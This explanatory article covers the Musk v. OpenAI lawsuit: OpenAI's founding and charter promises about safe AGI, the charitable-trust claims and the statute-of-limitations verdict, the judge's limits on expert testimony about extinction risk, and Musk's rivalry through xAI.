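# AI Safety Arguments Carried by a Competitor: Musk v. OpenAI

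## The lawsuit and the promise behind it

Musk v. OpenAI, formally *Musk v. Altman* (No. 4:24-cv-04722), is a federal lawsuit in Oakland, California. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, brought it in 2024 against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and against Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, with whom he had founded OpenAI in 2015. Musk said they had turned a charity built partly with his money into a business. They denied it and said that Musk, who by then owned the rival AI company xAI, was using the courts to slow a competitor. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late. The judge dismissed his claims on that ground, so the trial ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

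Musk v. OpenAI bears on AI safety because OpenAI's stated purpose, here called its safety mission, was to develop advanced AI safely and for the benefit of humanity, not for private gain. Musk, who owned a competitor, asked a jury to consider whether OpenAI had kept to that purpose. Former employees and safety groups have raised the same question.

### What OpenAI promised

According to Time (2026), Musk helped start OpenAI because he was concerned that Google would develop the most powerful AI systems and that other billionaires would control them. Documents from the period support this. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over the case, summarized them in her ruling of 15 January 2026, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (available on FindLaw). The founders had concluded that "someone other than Google" should build artificial general intelligence (AGI)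 and had agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement", and neither side disputed this.

OpenAI (2015) publicly introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. It also expressed the hope that AI would be spread as broadly and evenly as possible. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement the same day on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. In that copy, the sentence about spreading AI ends "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's site omits "safely". An early mission page stated more bluntly that OpenAI's mission was to "build safe AGI" and distribute the benefits widely.

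The legal paperwork was vaguer about safety. In a motion asking the judge to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) quoted the certificate of incorporation it filed in Delaware in 2015. The certificate gave the corporation's specific purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The resulting technology would benefit the public, and the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", meaning that it would release its work for anyone to use. The certificate also ruled out organizing the corporation for anyone's private gain. The purpose clause does not mention safety, and the words "seek to" and "when applicable" leave OpenAI a good deal of discretion. In April 2020 OpenAI amended the certificate, replacing the reference to open source with a looser aim of distributing the technology for the public benefit.

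The most specific safety commitment came in between, in a 2018 charter. OpenAI defined AGI there as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and said its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It also warned of a race in which developers would have no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. It was unusual for a technology developer to put such a promise in writing, but the promise had no outside enforcer, since the charter left OpenAI to judge which rivals counted as safety-conscious and how close they were to AGI.

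OpenAI has since changed its language. On 26 April 2026, the day before jury selection, it published a new statement of principles. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, found no mention in it of stepping aside for anyone. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the formal mission statement had already lost the word "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, traced that loss to the 2024 version, which kept a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. The 2018 charter has nearly the same sentence, but OpenAI removed the language about safety that used to accompany it. These changes are evidence about how the company describes itself, but they do not settle how carefully it builds or tests its models.

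### Musk's money, his exit and his own company

Gonzalez Rogers put Musk's donations at about $38 million, and AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) used the same figure. The total included payments of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's offices between September 2016 and September 2020. Musk gave a total of $44 million in earlier filings, and OpenAI put it at about $45 million, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026). It is unclear what accounts for the extra $6 million or $7 million.

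All of these sums are far below the $1 billion that OpenAI said its founding donors, including Musk, had jointly committed. They are also less than the $100 million that Musk claimed in a 2023 post to have given. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes how OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt pressed him on the gap at trial. But OpenAI's tax filings show only about $133 million in contributions from all donors between 2016 and 2020, so Musk supplied more than a quarter of the total.

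By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for AGI. According to the text of the ruling on FindLaw, which draws on their emails, Altman, Brockman and fellow founder Ilya Sutskever, a researcher, leaned towards adding a for-profit affiliate. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and the talks became a struggle for control. On 20 September Musk told the others to go off on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they committed themselves. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", and Brockman sent a similar assurance through a board member who worked for Musk.

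But in his private notes from that November, Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp, or benefit corporation, is a kind of for-profit company). The notes became some of Musk's best evidence.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 but kept paying its rent. Altman sent him a summary of the terms for a planned for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither. OpenAI set up the subsidiary that March, capped its investors' returns, and then moved its staff and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into it. When the news came out, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. His last payment to OpenAI is dated 14 September 2020. Microsoft invested $1 billion in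 July 2019, $2 billion more in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. In 2023 Musk launched xAI, a for-profit company that makes the Grok models and has since merged into SpaceX.

### From the first complaint to the verdict

- 29 February 2024: Musk sued in a California state court. He withdrew that suit on 11 June, the day before a hearing on whether the court should throw it out.
- August 2024: Musk filed the federal suit. In November he expanded it and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops a defendant from acting while a case is under way. He wanted to block OpenAI's planned conversion to a for-profit company.
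- March 2025: Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction but offered a fast trial. Fortune (2025) reported that in her view the case would turn on whether Musk's gifts had created a binding charitable trust.
- 5 May 2025: OpenAI dropped its plan to release the business from the nonprofit board's control. Musk's lawyer said that the suit would continue.
- October 2025: OpenAI restructured anyway, in a different form. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose along with its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit arm stayed in control, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).
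- 15 January 2026: Gonzalez Rogers denied OpenAI's motion for summary judgment, a request to decide a case without a trial because the evidence leaves nothing to dispute. That sent the case to a jury.
- 27 April to 18 May 2026: The trial ran for three weeks, with testimony from Musk, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. After the verdict Musk said that he would take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

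### Who sued whom, and for what

xAI sued alongside Musk, so the competitor was formally a party to the case. The defendants were Altman, Brockman, many OpenAI entities and Microsoft. OpenAI brought counterclaims against Musk. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers split the case into two phases and left xAI's claims for the second, which is mostly about antitrust law. The 2026 trial covered only the first phase, in which Musk sued as a donor. On the day of the verdict, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* that both sides were turning to the possible second phase.

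The complaint began with 26 claims. According to the list in OpenAI's motion, the judge dismissed thirteen of them, including breach of an express contract and racketeering. In October 2025 Musk gave up the argument that the founders had an implied contract. Days before the trial, he dropped two fraud claims that the judge had already found strong enough for a jury. He said the remaining claims related "most directly" to his goal of holding OpenAI to its charitable mission. That left two claims against OpenAI and its leaders (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*) and a dependent claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped.

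One of the two claims was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust is a legal duty to use donated property only for the charitable purpose for which the donor gave it. Proving one requires an intention to create the trust, property to put in it and a charitable purpose, and the dispute here was over the purpose. A gift to a hospital for medical research creates a trust, but a gift for whatever the hospital needs does not. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had given for general purposes. Musk answered that he had attached two terms, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. Neither term was about safety as such. The judge found the evidence mixed enough to need a trial, without deciding whether Musk was right.

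The other claim was unjust enrichment, which means unjustly keeping a benefit received at someone else's expense. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had done this as OpenAI's value soared. Brockman testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion.

Before the case could reach a jury, Musk had to show standing, the right to bring a particular claim to court. This is a real obstacle in charity cases. California let only its attorney general enforce a charitable trust until 1964, when the state's supreme court also allowed suits by people with a "special interest" in the trust. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk lacked that interest because his money had passed through intermediaries. Some went through a sponsor that collected donations while OpenAI waited for tax-exempt status, and some through donor-advised funds, whose managers legally own the money and take only advice from the donor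 about where to send it. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument in the ruling on FindLaw. Musk had advised the funds to give to OpenAI and they had done so, and she thought a contrary rule would make a great many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

Musk lost on timing. The statute of limitations, the law that sets how long a person has to sue, ran from when he discovered the alleged wrong or had reason to. The cut-off was August 2021, three years before the federal suit, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he discovered the wrong in 2023, with Microsoft's $10 billion investment. OpenAI pointed to his suspicions in 2017 and to the papers Altman sent him in 2018 and 2019. Timing was the first of eight questions on the verdict form, and an answer against Musk would make the rest unnecessary. Those concerned the merits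 of the case, meaning whether a binding promise existed and whether OpenAI broke it. The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not have to adopt its verdict, but she did.

Musk sought as much as $134 billion, the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts, and an order making OpenAI a nonprofit research organization again. If he won, the judge was to consider those requests at a separate hearing. In April 2026 he asked that any money go to OpenAI's charitable arm instead of to him, a change that OpenAI's lawyers called a "legal ambush". Chat GPT Is Eating the World notes that the judge ruled out punitive damages because Musk was no longer seeking compensation for himself. The change weakens the simplest version of the charge that he was suing for profit. It does less to rebut the charge that he was suing to damage a rival, because losing $134 billion, its chief executive and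 its president would have hurt OpenAI's business whoever received the money.

### The harms that people feared

Someone who cares about the safety mission but not much about either company could fear three kinds of damage from a case like this. One is that the cause may look self-interested. In its 2025 motion, OpenAI described the suit as the work of "a frustrated commercial competitor", and Savitt told the jury that it was too late to "gin up something to harm a competitor". A listener who believes this about Musk may well take the worry about OpenAI less seriously.

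The cause's other supporters can also become entangled in the quarrel. People who are not parties to a case can submit a written argument to the court, called an amicus brief (its author is an amicus, plural amici). Former OpenAI employees submitted one in April 2025. Anyone who files such a brief in support of a billionaire's lawsuit risks being suspected of working for the billionaire.

The last fear is that people will take a defeat as a verdict on safety itself. Two headlines about the same result show how easily that could happen. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* identifies the winner, but readers needed a headline like the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) to learn what the jury had left undecided.

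## What the court would and would not hear about AI safety

Even if Musk had sued in time, the jury would not have decided whether OpenAI builds dangerous AI, because neither of his remaining claims was about that. Anyone who fears what a company's AI might do has to restate that fear several times before a court can rule on it, and each restatement leaves out part of the concern.

### From a worry to a claim

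The original worry is about harm to the public, but a plaintiff in an American federal court must show an injury of their own that has happened or is about to happen, that the defendant caused, and that a court order could remedy. Someone whom an AI product has harmed may meet that test. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone usually cannot, because the harm lies in the future and threatens everyone else as much as them. Judges leave such widely shared grievances to legislatures, so the scale of the danger counts against the plaintiff.

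A court can more easily consider concerns about AI safety when a company has made a promise about it, because a judge can ask whether the company kept that promise. OpenAI had made several public statements about safety, the most specific of them in its 2018 charter. But only developers that made such promises can be sued for breaking them, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company that has never mentioned safety to keep quiet.

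Public statements of purpose are also rarely contracts. Musk originally said that he and Altman had a contract, a "founding agreement" to create OpenAI. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* (2026) pointed out that a contract among individuals to form a nonprofit would be rare. Donors who want to bind a charity normally sign a gift agreement with the charity itself. Neither of Musk's contract claims remained by the time of the trial.

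The remaining issue was the money. Charitable trust law makes a promise enforceable when a donor has attached it to a gift, as illustrated by one of the cases Gonzalez Rogers relied on in the ruling on FindLaw. A foundation funded a professorship in cardiothoracic surgery at UCLA, on terms that would move the money to another medical school if UCLA did not meet them. UCLA took the money and failed to hire anyone qualified. In 2005 a California appeals court held that the donor could sue. A judge can check terms like those fairly easily, in this case by finding out whether UCLA hired a qualified professor.

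Musk claimed that his gifts came with two terms, open source and nonprofit status. He did not claim safe development as a term, and it would be much harder to check. The two terms he chose are only loosely related to safety. A nonprofit could meet both by publishing all its work without testing any of it, and a careful company that withheld its most dangerous models would still break both. Open release can also make AI less safe, because it gives a powerful model to anyone who wants to misuse it.

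The remedies listed in OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) concerned OpenAI's money, structure and leaders. None would have required a safety test, an outside audit or a delay in releasing a model.

Finally, Musk had to prove what he and OpenAI had said to each other about his gifts, mostly between 2015 and 2018. This part of the argument had the least to do with AI. OpenAI said in its motion that its tax filings and audited accounts showed no restricted donations. A lawyer for Microsoft told The American Lawyer (2026) after the verdict that nobody had informed Microsoft of any conditions and that it had found none in its checks. Musk's side had an email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who heard in March 2018 about OpenAI's plans for a commercial venture. Scott wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew, and could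 not imagine that they had paid for an open project so that it could become a closed, for-profit one. The email is decent evidence of how the gifts looked from outside, but it does not show what Musk had told OpenAI.

Much of Musk's cross-examination was about caps on investors' profits. He testified that OpenAI's 2019 and 2021 investment deals had not troubled him because returns were capped, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), though he said a cap could be set so high that it meant nothing. The judge's January ruling put the cap "north of $250 billion". Whether that is really a cap is a fair question to ask about a charity, but nobody could learn from the answer how well OpenAI tests its models.

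### Who could sue

California's Corporations Code allows the following parties to sue over a breach of a nonprofit corporation's charitable trust: the corporation or a member acting in its name, its officers and directors, anyone with a property or contract interest in the assets, the state attorney general, and anyone the attorney general authorizes. Former directors are not on the list. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who removed Altman in November 2023, lost their seats when he returned a few days later. Musk had left the board in 2018, so Gonzalez Rogers reasoned that any right he had must come from an interest in OpenAI's assets.

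The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had the clearest authority to act for the public. They did not need to have donated to OpenAI to use it. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Gonzalez Rogers recounted that both had investigated OpenAI's restructuring around October 2025 and neither had objected. She let OpenAI's witnesses mention that they had negotiated with the two offices, but not how the negotiations ended. Nobody from either office was going to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have cross-examined them about the outcome. Critics who thought the attorneys general too lenient could complain to them but could not force them to sue.

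Members of the public had even weaker grounds to sue. In 1964, California's supreme court allowed people with a "special interest" in a charity to bring cases, but it also wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation". Gonzalez Rogers read the court's main concern as lawsuits from the general public. A small group that a charity exists to serve, such as the residents of a particular care home, can sometimes show a special interest. OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity is so broad that everyone has the same interest in it, so nobody has a special one.

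Safety groups could not bring the claim either, though they could lobby the attorneys general or offer the court an amicus brief. Demonstrators against both Musk and Altman became a regular sight outside the courthouse, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

The role therefore fell to Musk, a donor who was willing to sue. Gonzalez Rogers had provisionally accepted his standing as a donor, and he could afford years of litigation, which few people with a complaint about a charity can. Nobody chose him as the best person to speak for the public.

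### When courts trust a rival

xAI might have had a route of its own, as a competitor. In some fields Congress and the courts depend on rivals to protect the public. The Lanham Act, a federal statute, allows a company to sue a competitor for false advertising but gives consumers no such right. In *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), a pomegranate juice company sued over a Coca-Cola drink with a label that featured pomegranate and blueberry, although those two juices made up only 0.5% of it. Coca-Cola argued that federal food regulation ruled out the suit. The Supreme Court let POM go ahead, partly because competitors know their own market and may notice unfair practices sooner than regulators do. POM then lost before a jury in 2016, so the ruling had won it a hearing and nothing more.

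Judges are warier of rivals who sue in antitrust cases. Brunswick, a maker of bowling equipment, took over bowling centers that had not paid for their equipment and kept them open. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat, a competing operator, complained that it would have earned more if the centers had closed. The Supreme Court ruled against Pueblo in *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). It held that a plaintiff must show "antitrust injury", a loss that comes from whatever makes the defendant's conduct illegal. Pueblo's loss came from facing more competition, which antitrust law protects.

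The two cases differ in whether the same conduct hurts both the competitor and the public. A misleading label can cheat shoppers and take sales from an honest juice company, whereas bowlers gained from having more lanes to choose from. An AI company that loses customers because a rival falsely advertised that it had run safety tests is in a position like POM's. If it loses them because the rival raised more money and built better models, its position is like Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat's, even if the rival is also reckless.

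Musk and xAI tried both approaches, bringing false advertising claims under federal and California law and a claim under the Clayton Act, the antitrust statute at issue in *Brunswick*. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed all three, according to the list in OpenAI's motion, though other antitrust claims were still waiting for the second phase. Musk's surviving claim as a donor has no equivalent of the antitrust injury test, so he never had to show that his interests lined up with the public's. His rivalry with OpenAI bore on his credibility instead, and the judge called his involvement in xAI "highly relevant" in the pretrial order.

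### The dispute over Stuart Russell

Musk's expert on AI safety was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years and co-wrote a standard textbook on it. He had also publicly supported a brief in the case by the advocacy group Encode. Russell offered four opinions:

- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
- Without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling it, AI presents substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider effects on society.
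- Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks.
- If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic.

OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Stuart Russell altogether. Its motion called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "dystopian" and "speculative", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, a civil society group that had criticized OpenAI's restructuring, responded that Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that a reckless race between developers had no bearing on the case, though OpenAI's own charter warns of one. OpenAI could believe AI is dangerous and still object to Russell's evidence, but calling his views "dystopian" is hard to reconcile with Altman's having signed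 the statement.

At a hearing on 13 March, the lawyers argued largely about numerical estimates of AI risk. According to Local News Matters, OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell put the risk of an existential disaster at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years. (That would compound to roughly 10 to 26 percent over the decade.) The lawyer said the estimate had no scientific basis and might make jurors worry about themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers replied that they were citing industry leaders' estimates only to support the view that a risk existed.

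On 25 March Gonzalez Rogers admitted the first three opinions. OpenAI had objected that Russell had no opinion on its safety practices, but she thought he could still help jurors decide whether it had broken its commitments by pursuing profit. She excluded the fourth because Russell cited other people's probabilities without adopting them, and an expert may not simply repeat what others have said. She also excluded it under a federal rule that lets a judge keep out relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value.

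Russell's pretrial testimony, from 2 December 2025, supports her on the numbers. In a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he mentioned a 25 percent estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu and said he did not know where Acemoglu had got it. But Russell's main argument did not depend on any particular estimate. He thought that people would accept a risk of about 1 in 100 million a year, and that nothing the experts and AI company chiefs had said suggested the real risk was close to that. On this view, developers have to show that their systems are safe, and they have not done so. The ruling kept both the numbers and this argument from the jury.

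### The exchange of 30 April

The dispute resumed on the morning of 30 April, before the jurors came in, when OpenAI objected to a slide that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo had prepared for Russell's testimony. The slide referred to the risk of a catastrophic event. According to The Mendocino Voice, Molo argued that the judge had barred only numerical estimates.

He had a point, because her reasoning in March concerned only probabilities, and Russell's fourth opinion, as worded, contained no number. But she had excluded the whole opinion, and she now said that Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all.

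Molo protested that it was ironic for OpenAI, a company that claims to care about AI safety, to keep the subject from the jury. "We all could die because of AI," he said, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers told him she believed that he believed it, but pointed out the irony that Musk was himself "creating a company that is in the exact same space". She added that plenty of people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands".

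She ended by saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," as quoted in Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). She said a federal court might hold such a trial one day, but this one would not get sidetracked.

### What the jury heard anyway

Testifying on 4 May, Russell listed several risks of AI: racial and gender discrimination, job losses, misinformation, and emotional attachments that lead some chatbot users into psychosis (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, AP). He also said that whichever company reached AGI first would gain a large and growing lead, and that this "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. This part of his testimony came close to the forbidden subject and was the nearest to the warning in OpenAI's charter.

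The Verge's live report *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks* questioned what Russell's testimony had to do with the dispute. The reaction is understandable, because jurors got a general lecture about AI. Russell had no opinion to give about OpenAI's own safety work, and he could not tell jurors how badly he thought the race might end.

Accounts of Russell's fee differ. Ortutay and O'Brien put it at $5,000 an hour, while The Verge gave $4,000 an hour for the first 40 hours and $1,500 after that. At The Verge's rates, the first 40 hours would cost $160,000. Expert witnesses normally charge for their time, and Russell was warning about AI long before Musk's lawyers hired him. Still, Musk owned an AI company and was paying the main scientific witness on AI safety.

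Musk faced fewer limits when he testified. Ortutay and O'Brien wrote that he "managed to skirt" the judge's guidance. When his lawyer asked him what AGI was, he added that it was close and that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. He said he had "extreme concerns". According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, he also warned of AI "killing us all" and said the only protection was to keep profit-seekers away from it. He later acknowledged that xAI was for-profit.

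"Skirt" may be a little unfair, at least for that last remark. Axios published its account before Musk's final day on the stand, so he made the remark before the exchange of 30 April. The March order had restricted what Russell could say as an expert, while Musk was explaining his own reasons for founding a nonprofit. His fears were part of that explanation whether or not they were justified. The result was still perverse, because the jury heard about extinction from a competitor of the defendant rather than from the scientist.

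Musk was also a poor witness on how OpenAI handles safety. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked what he knew about its safety protocols, and Musk answered that a company seeking profit could not be safe. When Savitt then asked about OpenAI's "safety card", Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" The term is an informal name for the document that describes a model's capabilities, limitations and safety tests.

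Better evidence came from people who had worked at OpenAI. On 7 May jurors heard from a former employee who had worked on safety, a director who had voted to fire Altman and an expert on nonprofits. According to a report in The Mendocino Voice (2026), all three suggested that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. She did not believe him, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Although her allegation concerned a specific safety check, it mattered at the trial mainly as evidence about Altman's honesty. On OpenAI's side, an employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

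Jurors did not see a series of posts from 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left. Gonzalez Rogers did not name him in the pretrial order, but the date matches posts by Jan Leike, a former head of long-term safety research at OpenAI, who wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. The posts were hearsay, meaning statements made outside court by someone whom the other side cannot question. Musk's lawyers said they were offering them only to show that Musk had no reason to discover the alleged wrong sooner. The judge rejected that argument because Musk claimed to have discovered it in 2023, a year before the posts.

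### Did the judge dismiss the danger?

TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die* said that the judge "shut down claims AI could pose a real-world threat" in the exchange of 30 April, though it also agreed that the case was about something else. Her reply to Molo about what he believed does sound skeptical. NTD also quoted her as saying that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible", which might imply that extinction was not one of them.

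The same NTD article quotes her as saying "There are risks, sure." Its wording may be unreliable, because it gets her name wrong and prints "eviscerating a company" where other outlets have "creating". But she also found Russell qualified to testify about AI's risks, allowed him to call them substantial, and suggested that a court might one day hold a trial about them. She is unlikely to have done this if she thought the danger was imaginary.

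The judge was probably applying ordinary rules of evidence. How dangerous AI is would not tell jurors whether Musk attached terms to his gifts or whether OpenAI misused his money. The best argument for admitting expert testimony about the danger is that fear of disaster explained why the founders chose a charity. But neither side disputed that they had been afraid, so Musk hardly needed an expert to prove it.

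She was also strict with evidence that would have helped OpenAI. She kept out the attorneys general's decisions and the findings of a law firm's investigation into Altman's dismissal, in both instances because she did not want a "mini-trial" on a side issue. She used the same phrase when she limited questions about xAI's articles of incorporation.

The judge did not rule on relevance alone. In March she found Russell's first three opinions relevant and excluded the fourth as unreliable and prejudicial. She did not speak as if the whole subject lay outside the case until 30 April.

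The rules of evidence do not explain the judge's comment about Musk's hands. Whether an expert may discuss extinction does not depend on whether the plaintiff builds the same technology as the defendant, and according to NTD she immediately said that it didn't matter. The jury was out of the room, but reporters heard the comment and repeated it widely. TechRadar called her reply to Molo "a withering rebuttal", although it did not contradict what he had said about the danger.

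## Musk's own interests as OpenAI's main answer

When William Savitt cross-examined Musk for OpenAI, he attacked Musk's motives rather than his fears about AI. According to Axios, Savitt argued that Musk wanted to profit from AGI at least as much as the people he was suing, and implied that Musk worried more about safety when somebody else was in charge. The defendants went further in closing arguments, saying that Musk had sued to gain an advantage for xAI and had himself done what he accused them of doing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

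OpenAI took the same argument to regulators. On 6 April 2026, three weeks before the trial, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk. Kwon wrote that Musk had repeatedly tried to take over the nonprofit "for his personal gain", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

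Musk asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to keep xAI's business, its Grok chatbot and his 2025 offer for OpenAI's assets out of the trial, and she mostly refused. In her pretrial order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she wrote that his "credibility and potential financial incentives are directly at issue". She also allowed some questions about his politics, to the extent that he had tried to use political power against competitors' projects such as Stargate, OpenAI's data-center venture. She excluded his alleged ketamine use during the 2017 negotiations because OpenAI had no other evidence of it.

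### The fight over control

The most convincing part of OpenAI's account concerns events more than five years before xAI was founded. OpenAI (2025) described them in its countersuit, filed on 9 April 2025. The countersuit is one side's version, but it quotes emails the founders wrote at the time.

According to OpenAI, Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever agreed in 2017 that they needed a for-profit company, but fell out over who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive, own a majority of the shares and control a majority of the board. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". On 15 September his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a Delaware corporation named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. OpenAI also alleged that Musk said he needed most of the equity because he required $80 billion to build a self-sustaining colony on Mars.

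Sutskever's objection had a lot to do with safety. He wrote to Musk that although Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, the negotiation had shown that "absolute control is extremely important to you". He argued that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", so it should not create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Musk responded with his threat to stop funding OpenAI.

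Musk suggested making OpenAI part of Tesla in late 2017 and again in early 2018, with Tesla serving as its "cash cow". He thought no other plan could "even hope to hold a candle to Google" and that OpenAI was otherwise heading for "certain failure". The others at OpenAI turned him down. At his last meeting with the whole staff, he urged them to raise billions of dollars a year however they could.

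These emails seriously weaken the claim that Musk always insisted on a nonprofit. As early as 2015, he advised that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better. The emails also weaken his claim that he donated on the condition that OpenAI be open source. In January 2016, Sutskever proposed that OpenAI become less open as it got closer to building AI, and said it would be fine not to share the science. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed.

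The emails are stronger evidence that Musk wanted control than that he did not care about safety. Someone who feared Google and trusted himself could want both safe AI and to be in charge of it. The word "initial" also matters, since OpenAI conceded in its countersuit that he had demanded sole control "at least in the short term". Ortutay and O'Brien reported Brockman's testimony that Musk had once seemed open to having Altman as chief executive but in the end "said people needed to know he was in charge". Brockman had a stake of about $30 billion to protect, but the emails support him on this point.

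### xAI and the $97.4 billion bid

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 but did not announce it until 12 July. It began as a public benefit corporation, the same for-profit form that OpenAI's business took in October 2025. According to OpenAI, two things Musk did between incorporating xAI and announcing it look different once one knows the company existed.

Days after incorporating xAI, Musk signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause on AI more advanced than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. OpenAI's lawyers argued that a pause would have stalled OpenAI while Musk caught up. It might have, but Stuart Russell and many others who owned no AI company signed the same letter, so Musk's interest is weak evidence about whether a pause was a good idea.

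A few weeks later, Musk's personal lawyer asked OpenAI for confidential internal documents. The lawyer said that Musk, as a former donor and director, wanted to make sure Microsoft was not exploiting or corrupting OpenAI. OpenAI alleged that neither Musk nor the lawyer mentioned the competitor Musk was building. If so, this counts against him more than the call for a pause, because he would have been using his standing as a concerned donor to get a rival's documents.

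xAI joined the federal lawsuit as a plaintiff in November 2024, when Musk expanded it. The injunction he sought that month would, according to OpenAI, have halted large parts of its business as well as the restructuring. Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments about it on 4 February 2025. Six days later, before she had ruled, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer of $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The bidders included xAI and several funds that had invested in Musk's other companies.

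OpenAI called it a "sham bid" and gave these reasons:

- The letter came with no evidence that the bidders had the money.
- None of them had examined OpenAI's books, though the letter claimed to base the price on its financial results and projections.
- Musk's lawyer gave the letter to the Wall Street Journal before it reached the board.
- One backer, the investor Ron Baron, said on CNBC that he had committed $5 million, about 0.005% of the price. OpenAI alleged that he went on to suggest the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI.
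- The figure was a joking reference to 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks.

The board rejected the offer unanimously on 14 February. According to Newsday, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff later replied that directors who had "genuinely considered the bid" would have seen how serious it was. He also found it telling that OpenAI thought having to pay fair market value for the assets would interfere with its plans.

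Toberoff's second point is better than his first. When a charity is about to give up control of a valuable business, a high outside offer makes it harder to undervalue the charity's share. The bid could have protected the charity in this way even if Musk never expected to buy anything. But the bid is hard to reconcile with the remedy he wanted at trial. He asked the court to turn OpenAI back into a nonprofit research organization, though he had earlier offered to buy its assets with a group that included his own for-profit company.

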